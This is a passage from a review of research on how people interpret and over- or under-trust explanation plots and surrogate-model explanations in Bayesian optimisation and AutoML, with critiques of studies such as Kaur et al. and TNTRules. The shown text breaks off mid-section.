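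Shapley values can come with uncertainty estimates. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process that is a sum of separate parts, one for each input and each combination of inputs. This structure lets them compute an exact mean and variance for every Shapley value, in time that grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially. The paper presents this as a general method, not one for tuning, but an optimiser with this kind of surrogate could report, for example, that a batch size contributed 6 points, give or take 5.

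## Data scientists who misread explanation plots

Moosbauer and colleagues measured how far a plot can be from the truth, but they did not test how people read the plots. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists a model, an explanation tool and a dataset with known faults. Most participants missed most of the faults, yet felt confident that they understood the plots. The study used ordinary predictive models and no optimiser.

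### Planted faults

The team interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work, then built a test around six of those problems. The test used the Adult Income dataset, a public extract from the 1994 US census, and a model that predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model in a programming notebook. Six used a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so its plots show exactly what the model computes. The other five used SHAP plots of a more complex model built from many decision trees. Everyone received a printed tutorial on their tool.

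| Problem | Form it took in the test | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question about whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | A request to improve the model by looking at 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values filled in | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
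| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicated categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." kept separate | 1 of 11 |

The team counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, or asked for more tests. The question about outdated data nearly stated the problem, but participants had to notice the four faults in the data itself without a prompt. They made only 11 of 44 possible detections of those faults, yet still rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

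The filled-in ages caused a spike at 38 in the plot of age against income. One GAM user commented on the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, got a result that matched SHAP's, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the test used the same faulty data, so the results would have matched whether or not the effect was real.

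Two of the 11 data scientists relied on the tools too little. One objected that the GAM plots were only visualisations, with no interpretation. The other grew sceptical of SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores.

### What the axes mean

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Each respondent saw plots from one tool and had access to its tutorial. One task was to describe what the axes represent. In every plot, one axis shows a score for how much an input contributes to the model's predictions.

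| Description of the score axis | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one input | Plot of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand it | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many in the last group thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true incomes in the data. Someone who mistakes a score for a prediction might read 0.4 as a 40% chance of a high income, when it is only one input's contribution to a total.

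GAM users answered more factual questions about their plots correctly than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. But people can still draw wrong conclusions from a plot that matches its model exactly, as the GAM user who accepted the spike at 38 did.

### Nonsense explanations

Ninety-seven of the 197 respondents saw manipulated plots. The team had rearranged the names of the inputs so that those with the least influence on the model appeared to have the most, and vice versa. The models were the same as in the other group.

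Respondents who saw the nonsense plots were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable as those who saw the real plots. They were less confident that the *model* was reasonable, but rated it no less ready for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable deployment rating, and few mentioned any suspicion of the data, the model or the tool.

Kaur and colleagues find the lower confidence in the model reassuring because it means that people paid some attention to the plots. But the manipulation had changed only the explanation. Respondents couldn't have known this for certain, yet their ratings suggest that they assumed the explanation was accurate and blamed the model for the oddities in the plots. Over-trust in an explanation can therefore reduce trust in the thing it explains. An engineer who sees an absurd curve after a tuning run might likewise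 suspect the network or the training data, when the cause is a surrogate fitted to too few evaluations.

More experienced respondents read the plots more accurately, had less confidence in the explanations and the model, and were less willing to deploy the model. The paper describes the correlations between experience and confidence as strong, but they were −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. The team had not preregistered this analysis. Clear exceptions included a respondent with two months of experience who worried about the spike in the late thirties and one with four years who saw no "red flags" in a manipulated plot.

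*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) supports the link between understanding and caution. It tested six kinds of explanation plot, two of them from SHAP, on loan recommendations from biased models, and found that people who understood the plots better trusted the models less.

### The plot, the tool's reputation and a familiar story

One suggestion is that people accept such explanations because the mere presence of a plot is persuasive. A participant in the 2020 study said of the GAM tool, "It's very transparent, and that makes me trust it more." The results with manipulated plots suggest that this isn't the full explanation, because respondents' confidence in the model depended partly on what the plots showed.

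A more direct test uses a *placebic* explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several such tests, and their results conflict. In a study of a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations changed trust as much as real ones. In another study, they increased trust only if people thought a human had written them. In a third, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

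*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding an explanation never raised people's stated trust, and that it lowered their trust in a classifier with 97% accuracy. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, people reported the most mistrust when the explanations were random. Nobody seemed to trust a classifier with 3% accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. The participants labelled the same items themselves, so they could see the classifier's mistakes, whereas the user of an optimiser cannot see a surrogate's mistakes at settings that nobody has evaluated.

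The content of an explanation may affect trust more than its presence. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts judged a model that they found untrustworthy when they saw how it worked, but two of three simplified explanations led people to trust it. The experts seemed to be checking mainly for race and gender, and to trust the model when the explanation left them out.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's written commentary to explanation plots increased people's trust and raised their ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. Those ratings do not measure whether people understood the plots correctly. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) measured performance, comparing eight versions of the Shapley value in risk analysis with the same data, model and interface. None of them made analysts more accurate, but several made them significantly more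 confident. This is similar to the 2020 result, though the task was different and the explanations were newer.

There is less evidence about the effect of a tool's reputation. One participant in the 2020 study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another, who admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, relied on SHAP's popularity. But Kaur and colleagues did not vary reputation, for example by showing some people the same plots under an unknown name. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that belief in an authority can make a shallow explanation seem deep. That would fit these remarks, but the essay does not test it on them. Despite SHAP's popularity, several experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, found its plots confusing, and two thought they might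 mislead people.

There is somewhat better evidence that data scientists trust plots that fit what they already believe. Several respondents to the 2020 survey made up stories to explain what they saw. One accepted that widowed people earn more because "they are more likely to inherit assets". Another, looking at a manipulated plot, concluded that an educated, married, full-time worker would have a high income, "which makes actual sense", but the respondent could have reached that conclusion without the plot. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which explanations had little effect on trust when the system's decisions already matched people's expectations. It also warns that user studies of explanations often disagree with one another.

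### Less time and more wrong answers

The 2020 study had no group without explanation tools, so it could not show whether the plots made people worse at finding faults. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They recruited 119 machine-learning practitioners and gave them the income data with two of the earlier faults (the filled-in ages and the redundant education inputs). One group had a model and a notebook but no explanation tool. Two groups had static plots, from a GAM or from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google that let them change inputs and compare cases. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

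| Group | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 59% |
| GAM plots | 3.9 | 3.3 | 44% |
| SHAP plots | 4.6 | 3.5 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 42% |

The paper explains the result by *bounded rationality*, the theory that people make decisions with limited time, information and attention, and so often *satisfice*, or accept the first answer that seems good enough. People with ready-made plots could find such an answer quickly, while those without them had to read documentation and write code, so they spent longer with the data. The group without a tool could still open hints, some of which contained similar plots, so the comparison is partly between getting plots at once and having to work for or ask for them.

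The times and scores fit this account, but the answers people chose are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Each question had five options. Two were correct, one of which was also the intuitive choice, two were wrong but plausible, and one was wrong and implausible. Random guessing would score 40%, and the four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. The paper also treats their preference for plausible answers as a sign of satisficing. They gave such answers 60% of the time, but three of the five options were plausible, so guessing would also give 60%. The tool users' answers were close to what guessing would produce, which is consistent with low effort but does not show that they were choosing whatever looked plausible.

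The results for the interactive tools also fit the theory poorly. Users of these tools reported at least as much mental effort as the group without a tool, but scored 17 to 18 points lower. The paper's interpretation is that complicated controls wore people out, and they fell back on guesses and assumptions. If so, much of their effort went into working the interface, and effort helps only when it goes into the data.

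Experience helped less in the 2024 study than it had in 2020. Practitioners with more machine-learning experience were no less likely to satisfice. Those who had spent more hours with explanation tools chose slightly fewer of the wrong answers suggested by a quick look at a plot, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation in those answers. Experience seems to help more with reading a value off a plot, which the 2020 questions tested, than with drawing a correct conclusion from it, which the 2024 questions tested.

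The results for confidence also differ. In 2020, people who felt they understood the plots read them more accurately (correlation 0.49), but in 2024, people who were more confident in their answers were less accurate (correlation −0.25). Some of this negative correlation may come from the group without a tool, which was more accurate and more cautious than the others.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

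People may also overestimate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
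3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain this illusion of understanding.

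Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted the procedure to SHAP. Their participants, most of them without practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders on a loan website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of default risk. Colours showed how much each detail about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Forty participants joined video calls with a moderator, and 107 worked alone online. All rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

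| Stage | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants predicted the model's output for new borrowers. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but less than they thought. By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group had lowered their ratings.

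The moderated group showed the classic illusion, as its self-ratings dropped significantly after participants wrote an explanation. The online group's ratings hardly moved until participants saw how many questions they had got wrong, and almost anyone would lower a self-rating after a poor test result. Online participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group. Chromik and colleagues suggest that writing an explanation corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort.

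The study gives limited evidence that the explanations *caused* the overconfidence. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions, and the explanations added 0.42. No group took the test without seeing explanations, so nobody knows whether ratings would have fallen just as far without them. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) report in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that even the prospect of an explanation can make people think they understand an algorithm. If that is right, part of the illusion may arise before people see an explanation.

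The reason for the drop is also in dispute. The standard account is that people discover gaps in their knowledge as they try to explain something. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that explaining one phenomenon can also lower people's ratings of how well they understand an unrelated one, so explaining may just make them more modest. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the first ratings may also be high because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An engineer who can set up a tuning run, read its plots and get a good network might make the same mistake and feel that they know why the settings work.

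### From predictive models to surrogates

Misread axes are likely to be a problem with optimisers too, because their explanation tools often use the same kinds of plot. Uncertainty bands may add to the confusion. In *FINCH* (2025), experienced machine-learning users tried a new plot of how inputs interact. They were unsure at first what its "uncertainty" referred to, and one thought it meant the uncertainty of the model's predictions. A reader of a partial dependence plot could easily make the same mistake and read a band that shows the spread of the individual curves as the surrogate's uncertainty.

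The filled-in ages are the closest parallel to a surrogate's default predictions. Kaur and colleagues replaced some ages with an average, much as a Gaussian process predicts its prior mean far from any evaluation. The false ages left a visible spike, and only 4 of 11 data scientists questioned it. A surrogate's default usually appears as a smooth, flat stretch, which gives readers less reason for suspicion. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines how people reason about matters outside an explanation's scope. For a surrogate, these include every setting far from the evaluations, even though the plot shows values there.

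The same behaviour is riskier with an optimiser, because its surrogate may rest on only 20 evaluations. The income dataset describes about 45,000 people, and both models in the 2020 study were right about 90% of the time on new cases. Engineers who trusted a surrogate's explanation as much as Kaur's participants trusted theirs would therefore be over-trusting it by a wider margin.

Prior belief may work differently with optimisers, because nearly everyone has ideas about who earns a high income, but few people have firm expectations about a new alloy or a network's momentum setting. They would have fewer beliefs for a plot to confirm, but also fewer to help them notice an error. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust false information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

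Unlike most participants in these studies, the user of an optimiser can also try a suggestion and see what happens. Chromik's online participants lowered their ratings only after seeing results, so regular results might keep an engineer's confidence in check. But a successful trial may lead the engineer to trust the whole plot, including parts that no evaluation supports. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people mistake a feeling of understanding for an ability to intervene. An engineer can intervene by narrowing the search to the range that looks best on the plot. To test the plot first, they would have to use an evaluation on a setting that the plot shows as poor and that the optimiser has hardly explored.

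## What AutoML users and designers expect from an optimiser

Kaur's participants read plots of models that somebody else had trained. People who run an optimiser also have to decide whether to accept what the search produced, and some want to learn from it why certain settings work. In interviews and experiments, many such users distrusted or avoided optimisers, and a few took an optimiser's reasons as facts about the problem. None of the studies tested whether people trusted the optimiser more when it was right than when it was wrong, so they are better evidence of what people want and assume than of how much over-trust there is.

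### Willingness to deploy

Automated machine learning (*AutoML*) software prepares data, chooses a type of model and tunes its hyperparameters, often by Bayesian optimisation. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) studied what information makes people trust the resulting models, treating trust as willingness to deploy a model.

The study began with four graduate students, who tried four commercial products for 30 minutes each. All four said they did not understand what the products were doing, and one said, "I have no idea what was done to the data."

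The team then ran an experiment with 20 students who had machine learning experience. Each student reviewed two packets of screenshots, in random order, about four models that an AutoML product had produced for deciding on loan applications. One packet showed the product's normal interface. The other added either charts of the input data with written comments, or a diagram of how the software had built new inputs from the original ones.

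| | Normal interface | With the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool (1–5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The models were the same in both packets, so most of the students changed their minds even though the models worked no better. This may have been reasonable, since seeing that the input data look sensible removes one reason for doubt. But the experiment included no model known to be flawed, so it could not show whether the additions would help people reject one. It also had no packet with an uninformative extra picture, which would have separated the effect of the content from the effect of seeing more. And the students only rated their own understanding, which is weak evidence because Kaur's respondents were as confident in nonsense plots as in real ones.

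The same students sorted 27 cards, each naming a piece of information, by importance for trust. They ranked measures and plots of the model's performance highest and how the software had tuned the hyperparameters lowest, just below the hyperparameter values themselves. How the software had built new inputs came 25th. Yet nine of the ten students who saw a diagram of this were willing to deploy a model, so what people say they need is apparently a poor guide to what changes their minds.

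Putting performance first makes sense, because a score on test data is a real result. But judging an explanation of the search requires knowing where in the search space the optimiser evaluated configurations, and these students would probably not have asked about that.

*XAutoML* (Zöller, Titov and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with a more varied group, including people from manufacturing and healthcare. The first version had 26 participants and the published version has 36. In the first version, performance again ranked first, followed by simplified models that imitate the AutoML model, such as a small decision tree. Subject-matter experts had little interest in the search space or the search strategy, mainly because they lacked the background to interpret them. The XAutoML tool shows the decision tree with a bar for its fidelity to the AutoML model, but users must check separately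 whether the AutoML model is right.

### Tuning in order to understand

Many practitioners tune hyperparameters to understand their model as well as to improve its performance. *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 machine-learning practitioners and a later survey of 71, of whom 31 finished the questionnaire. Over 97% of the survey participants tuned to improve performance, and 69% also did so to understand their model better.

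The study defines this understanding as the ability to predict how changing a hyperparameter will change a model's behaviour. Such a prediction is a claim about the objective function, often at settings nobody has tried. Practitioners who tune in order to understand therefore want knowledge that a surrogate often cannot provide.

Most practitioners who wanted to understand their models better tuned by hand. Interviewees described forming a hypothesis about a hyperparameter, changing its value and seeing what happened. This is slow, but it tests each hypothesis with a real evaluation, whereas someone reading a plot of a surrogate may never test what it suggests. Some practitioners used Bayesian optimisation to learn about their models, two to three times as often as they used grid search (trying every combination on a fixed grid) or random search. One interviewee used it "to get an idea in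 which region" the good hyperparameters lie. About 70% of those who wanted a better understanding believed they had achieved it, but the study did not test their predictions.

Hasebrook and colleagues recommend that tuning software produce reports on hyperparameters, and they list partial dependence plots among the available methods. Such reports would meet a demand, but a curve with the wrong slope would most harm practitioners who want to predict the effect of a change. The reports would therefore at least need uncertainty bands, which ordinary plots leave out.

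### Reasons for avoiding optimisers

The same study contains some of the best evidence that people use optimisers too little. Two interviewees had rejected Bayesian optimisation because they felt they did not understand how it worked. Others preferred grid search because it was easier to implement or because their readers would recognise it. Hasebrook and colleagues conclude that practitioners are reluctant to hand control to tools they do not understand, even when the tools work without that understanding.

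Distrust is only part of the reason practitioners tune by hand. Some did not want to set up new software, and one scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguments with colleagues over shared computers. An explanation of the surrogate would not have helped in either case. Bayesian optimisation was also the second most common method in the survey, after manual tuning. Some interviewees expected to beat it by hand because they knew their models well, but Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that manual tuning does better than advanced methods. Overconfidence in their own understanding may have led those interviewees to trust the optimiser too little.

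Experienced users tend to check AutoML's results. Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoML in The Wild*, interviewed 19 people who had used AutoML at work. Two called AutoML a "double black-box", because one opaque system produces another. Several did their own tests or drew their own charts, and many used AutoML only for some tasks.

Their checks vary in quality. A software engineer in finance compared AutoML's credit scores with those from the company's previous model and suspected a problem if they differed a lot. This would catch a gross error, but it would also cast doubt on a new model that corrected the old one's mistakes, and would miss any fault the two shared. A machine-learning engineer looked at the learning curves, which show how performance changes during training, and was inclined to trust the results if the curves made sense. Kaur's participants also judged plots by whether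 they made sense, and many accepted faulty data.

A researcher at a retailer praised a display of the search process because it helped the team cut "unnecessary search space". The display compared actual runs, which are better evidence than a surrogate's predictions. But a region can look unnecessary because the optimiser has tried few configurations there.

### Designers who expect every proposal to be better

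In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to improve the speed and accuracy of a way of touching distant objects in virtual reality. The virtual hand reaches farther than the real one. Two settings controlled the reach, and two controlled a vibration that signals contact. Half the designers adjusted the settings themselves. The other half tested 40 designs that a Bayesian optimiser proposed, touching 36 targets with each, and then chose from the best ones.

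The optimiser's group produced designs that were more accurate, with an average overshoot of 1.5 cm against 2.2 cm, and about as fast. They reported less mental effort but felt much less in charge. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence that their designs were optimal.

Chan and colleagues concluded from the interviews that designers expect each proposal to improve on the last. They do not say how many designers expected this, but the remarks they report show that it caused confusion. One designer said that "the new proposal suddenly appeared to be worse". Some thought the optimiser was "broken" or had got "lost", while others wondered whether their own poor performance had misled it. Ten of the 20 designers wanted some form of explanation.

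A working optimiser often proposes designs that turn out worse. One common acquisition function, *expected improvement*, shows why. It averages the amount by which a result might beat the best one so far, and counts every worse result as zero. If the aim is a low value, b is the best result so far, and μ and σ are the surrogate's predicted mean and standard deviation, then

EI = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (b − μ)/σ

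where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

Suppose the best overshoot so far is 1.5 cm. For design A, the surrogate predicts 1.6 cm with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. For design B, which is unlike anything tested, it predicts 2.2 cm with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The expected improvement is 0.008 cm for A and 0.14 cm for B, so the optimiser proposes B. Yet the surrogate predicts that B will be 0.7 cm worse than the current best, and there is about a 76% chance that it will be worse at all. B has the higher expected improvement because the formula counts any worse result as zero improvement, while a good result could be a large gain.

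Chan's optimiser used a version of this score for two aims, speed and accuracy, which gave designers another reason to be confused. It looked for designs that extended the set of best trade-offs between the two, so a slower but more accurate design could count as progress. The first ten of the 40 proposals were also random. A person tested each design by touching a random selection of targets, so the same design could have performed worse in a second test.

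According to Nezami and Anahideh, practitioners mainly rely on a plot of the best result found so far, updated after each round. This curve can never get worse, however many proposals fail, so it may encourage the false expectation that the optimiser's proposals steadily improve.

A designer who expects steady improvement assumes that the optimiser already knows roughly where the good designs are. Such a designer trusts the optimiser too much, and can come to trust it too little as soon as a proposal fails. Chan and colleagues suggest telling designers when the optimiser is exploring, so that they expect a risky test, but did not try this in the study.

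### Answers from a tuning log

Some newer tools promise to tell users what to change. Manai, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning*, want users to be able to ask, for example, what would raise a model's quality by 20%. The answer is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes how the inputs would have to change for the output to be different. The system works in four steps:

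1. An optimiser tries thousands of configurations of a classifier and logs the results.
2. The system fits a surrogate to the log.
3. The user fixes some conditions, such as how much data to use, and a search program looks for other hyperparameter values that the surrogate predicts will reach the requested score.
4. The system discards candidates that look implausible to the surrogate, then trains the classifier with each remaining candidate using several random seeds.

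The suggestions in the paper received real evaluations. It is less clear whether users would always wait for those evaluations, because the paper also presents the surrogate as a way to get fast answers "without repeated full model training", and no users took part in the tests.

Waiting would be wise. The table compares the surrogate's predictions with the results of real training for two search programs, DiCE and CFNOW. It reports F1 scores, which combine a classifier's precision and recall and run from 0 to 1. Each score is an average over ten suggestions, and the team trained each suggestion five times.

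| Dataset | DiCE, predicted | DiCE, real | CFNOW, predicted | CFNOW, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.715 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.670 | 0.864 | 0.574 | 0.386 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.456 | 0.895 | 0.497 | 0.000 |
| Phishing Websites | 0.639 | 0.940 | 0.494 | 0.932 |

The worst advice came from CFNOW on the breast cancer data. The surrogate predicted a score of about 0.5, but the real score was 0, so the trained classifiers found none of the cases they were meant to find. DiCE's suggested settings scored well after training, often much higher than predicted. A user would welcome the higher scores, but a surrogate that predicts 0.64 when the real score is 0.94 does not show why the settings work.

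Manai and colleagues say that the framework can give "locally reliable guidance". The surrogate's predictions support this for DiCE on Adult Income, where they accounted for 92% of the variation in held-out results. On the breast cancer and phishing data, the best surrogates accounted for only 42% and 43%, although each log contained thousands of trials. Manai and colleagues partly blame sampling bias, because the optimiser concentrated on good configurations. Even random configurations mostly scored near the maximum or near zero, with few in between.

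In the detailed example, from Adult Income, the user also asked for a smaller improvement than the 20% gain in the earlier question. The requested score was between 0.70 and 0.80, and the starting configuration already had a predicted score of 0.716. DiCE returned 16 alternatives in the requested range. The correlation between their predicted and real scores was 0.51, so the predictions accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the real scores. Someone who picked the alternative with the highest prediction could easily have missed the best one.

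### An optimiser that gives reasons in words

In *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*, Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) let designers talk to a Bayesian optimiser through a large language model. In each round, the optimiser produces eight candidate designs. The language model receives them with the surrogate's predicted means and variances, the results so far and the designer's request. It then picks one candidate and writes a reason for the choice.

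Designers mostly told the system what result they wanted and left it to work out how. Of 187 messages in two studies, 170 mentioned an outcome, such as better accuracy, and only 31 mentioned a particular setting. One participant liked being able to ask for more accuracy without fully understanding what each setting did. Very specific requests often failed, because none of the eight candidates met them.

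Some participants took more from the written explanations than the system could support. One valued having it "logically explain the causal relationship between parameters and outcomes", and used this to decide which settings to fix or adjust next. But the language model had only a few results and a surrogate's predictions to work from, and nobody had checked its causal account. This is a rare record of a user apparently treating an optimiser's explanation as knowledge of the objective function. Another participant was reassured because the system's stated reasoning matched their own.

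The system did not communicate uncertainty reliably. The language model was not instructed to discuss uncertainty. It sometimes wrote that a prediction was reliable because its variance was small, and at other times did not mention uncertainty at all. Niwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may make designers overconfident. Inferring reliability from a small variance is also doubtful, since a small variance only means that there are evaluations nearby.

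When the surrogate predicted a score outside the possible range, the system replaced it with the nearest possible value before passing it to the language model, to avoid confusing the designer. An impossible prediction is a sign that the surrogate has gone wrong, but the replacement could hide this by looking like an ordinary prediction of a perfect or terrible score.

The explanations did not clearly increase trust. In the second study, 12 people used both this system and an earlier one in which designers mark regions that the optimiser must avoid. Ratings of the systems' purpose, transparency and usefulness did not differ significantly, though 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Some participants trusted the earlier system more because they could see it following their instructions. Niwa and colleagues left out the trust questions about performance because participants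 could not easily judge whether they had reached their goals, so the ratings cannot show whether people trusted the system for good reasons.

They suggest that future versions include a note from the language model when the optimiser has explored few similar designs. The note would describe the search history, of which the software has an exact record.

### More trust or more accurate trust

Much of this research tries to increase trust. Drozdal and colleagues agree with researchers who hold that more transparency leads to more trust, and Nezami and Anahideh describe "gaining user trust" as the main focus of their metrics. If people reject good models and tune by hand when an optimiser would do better, persuading them to trust the optimiser would save time and improve results.

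The opposing view is that trust should match accuracy, so a good explanation sometimes makes people trust an optimiser less. Niwa and colleagues connect their worries about overconfidence to research on appropriate reliance, and cite earlier work suggesting that trust becomes better calibrated when users can check outputs and experiment for themselves.

A chart can raise people's trust in AutoML models without helping them tell sound models from flawed ones. Suppose an AutoML product makes 100 sound models and 100 flawed ones, and adding a chart raises the share that people would deploy from 15% to 80%, as in Drozdal's experiment. If the chart has the same effect on both groups, people deploy 65 more sound models and 65 more flawed ones. This would look like a success in a study that measures only average trust. To find out whether the chart helps, researchers would have to show people both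 kinds of model and see whether the chart widens the gap between how often they deploy sound models and how often they deploy flawed ones.

Explanations designed to win trust can also look better than they are. One of Nezami and Anahideh's metrics divides the range of values tried for each input by the allowed range, then averages over the inputs. Nezami and Anahideh interpret a value close to 1 as sufficient exploration, but two evaluations at opposite corners of the space score exactly 1, even with 60 inputs and no points tried in between.

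They also explain similar results in opposite ways. They compared two acquisition functions on a robot-pushing task and a standard test function, and the same one won both times. They credit the winner's greater exploration for the robot result, but say the loser explored too much on the test function. Both accounts may be correct, but each is based on a single starting sample and was written after the result was known. They tested the metrics on benchmark problems without users, so the claim that the metrics build trust is also untested.

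These studies contain more direct evidence of under-use than of over-trust. Practitioners told interviewers that they avoided optimisers they did not understand, and designers lost faith in one that was working normally. The evidence of over-trust consists of a few remarks and a large rise in willingness to deploy models of unknown quality. But the methods make under-use easier to detect, because people can report that they avoid a tool, but few would report trusting one too much, since they would have to know that they were wrong.

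*XAutoML* seems to have moved from establishing trust towards supporting understanding and validation. Its subtitle first described a tool for "Establishing Trust in Automated Machine Learning", but in the published version this became "Understanding and Validating Automated Machine Learning".

The same person can also have both problems, because an optimiser's outputs deserve different amounts of trust. A final setting that the user has tested several times deserves a lot, while a prediction far from all past evaluations deserves very little. An engineer might doubt the tested setting because the search seemed erratic, yet believe a smooth curve through a region nobody has tried. Asking the engineer whether they trust the tool would combine the two errors into one moderate score.

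## The egg-cooking experiment: explanations of an optimiser tested on 213 people

Chakraborty and colleagues asked 213 people to adjust a simulated egg cooker, starting from the imperfect settings that a Bayesian optimiser had recommended. With an explanation, people cooked almost twice as many perfect eggs and trusted the system slightly more. They report no evidence of over-reliance, but the experiment could not have detected over-reliance on the explanations, because all of them were accurate.

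### How TNTRules writes its rules

The explanations came from TNTRules, short for "Tune-No-Tune Rules", which Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2024) introduced in *Explainable Bayesian Optimization*. They designed it for engineers who take an optimiser's final recommendation and fine-tune a physical system by hand. It tells them which settings to leave alone and gives a range for each of the others. The program works as follows:

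1. It draws many random settings, spread evenly over the search space. The tests on artificial functions used 1,000.
2. It computes the surrogate's predicted mean and standard deviation at each one.
3. It groups similar rows of this table into clusters, merging them only while the predicted means in a cluster stay close together.
4. It writes one rule per cluster. The rule's condition is the range of each setting in the cluster. Its prediction is an interval from the lowest value of μ − 2σ to the highest value of μ + 2σ.
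5. It scores the rules and shows the user only the best.

Every row in the table is a prediction from the surrogate. The program leaves out the optimiser's real evaluations because they are few and mostly lie near good settings. Drawing settings evenly gives the table balanced coverage, but the surrogate is still fitted mostly to evaluations near good settings, so its predictions for neglected regions are guesses, as they are in a partial dependence plot.

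In the earlier example with two evaluations, the surrogate predicts about 0 between x = 3 and x = 5, with a standard deviation of about 1. TNTRules could put this whole range in one cluster and write, "If x is between 3 and 5, the result is between −2 and 2." The wide interval is a useful warning. But if the function had the earlier hidden valley of −3 at x = 4, the rule would be false there and still get a perfect fidelity score, because fidelity is the share of random settings in the rule's range for which the surrogate's prediction falls inside the interval. An uncertain surrogate even makes a high score easier to reach, because it widens the interval.

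One part of the ranking, a rule's "support", could also mislead users. Chakraborty and colleagues describe it as the rule's overlap with regions that contain actual data, but the algorithm computes it from the random settings and their predicted means, so a rule can score well with no evaluations in its range.

When the team applied TNTRules to the tuning of neural networks, fidelity ranged from 81% to 100%. They measured it against the surrogate because training real networks would have taken too much computation. On five artificial functions they could also compute true values, and fidelity was at least 98%. They checked rules made from true values against other true values, and rules made from the surrogate against the surrogate. An engineer needs to know how often a rule made from the surrogate is right about the real function, and neither comparison measures that.

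The method assumes that the surrogate fits the objective function well enough. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that if the fit is poor, the rules may describe the surrogate accurately but be of little use. They expect a poor surrogate to produce wide predicted intervals that would warn the user, but this works only if the user sees the intervals.

### A chart, a list of rules and a text

The egg study compared three ways of presenting the output of TNTRules:

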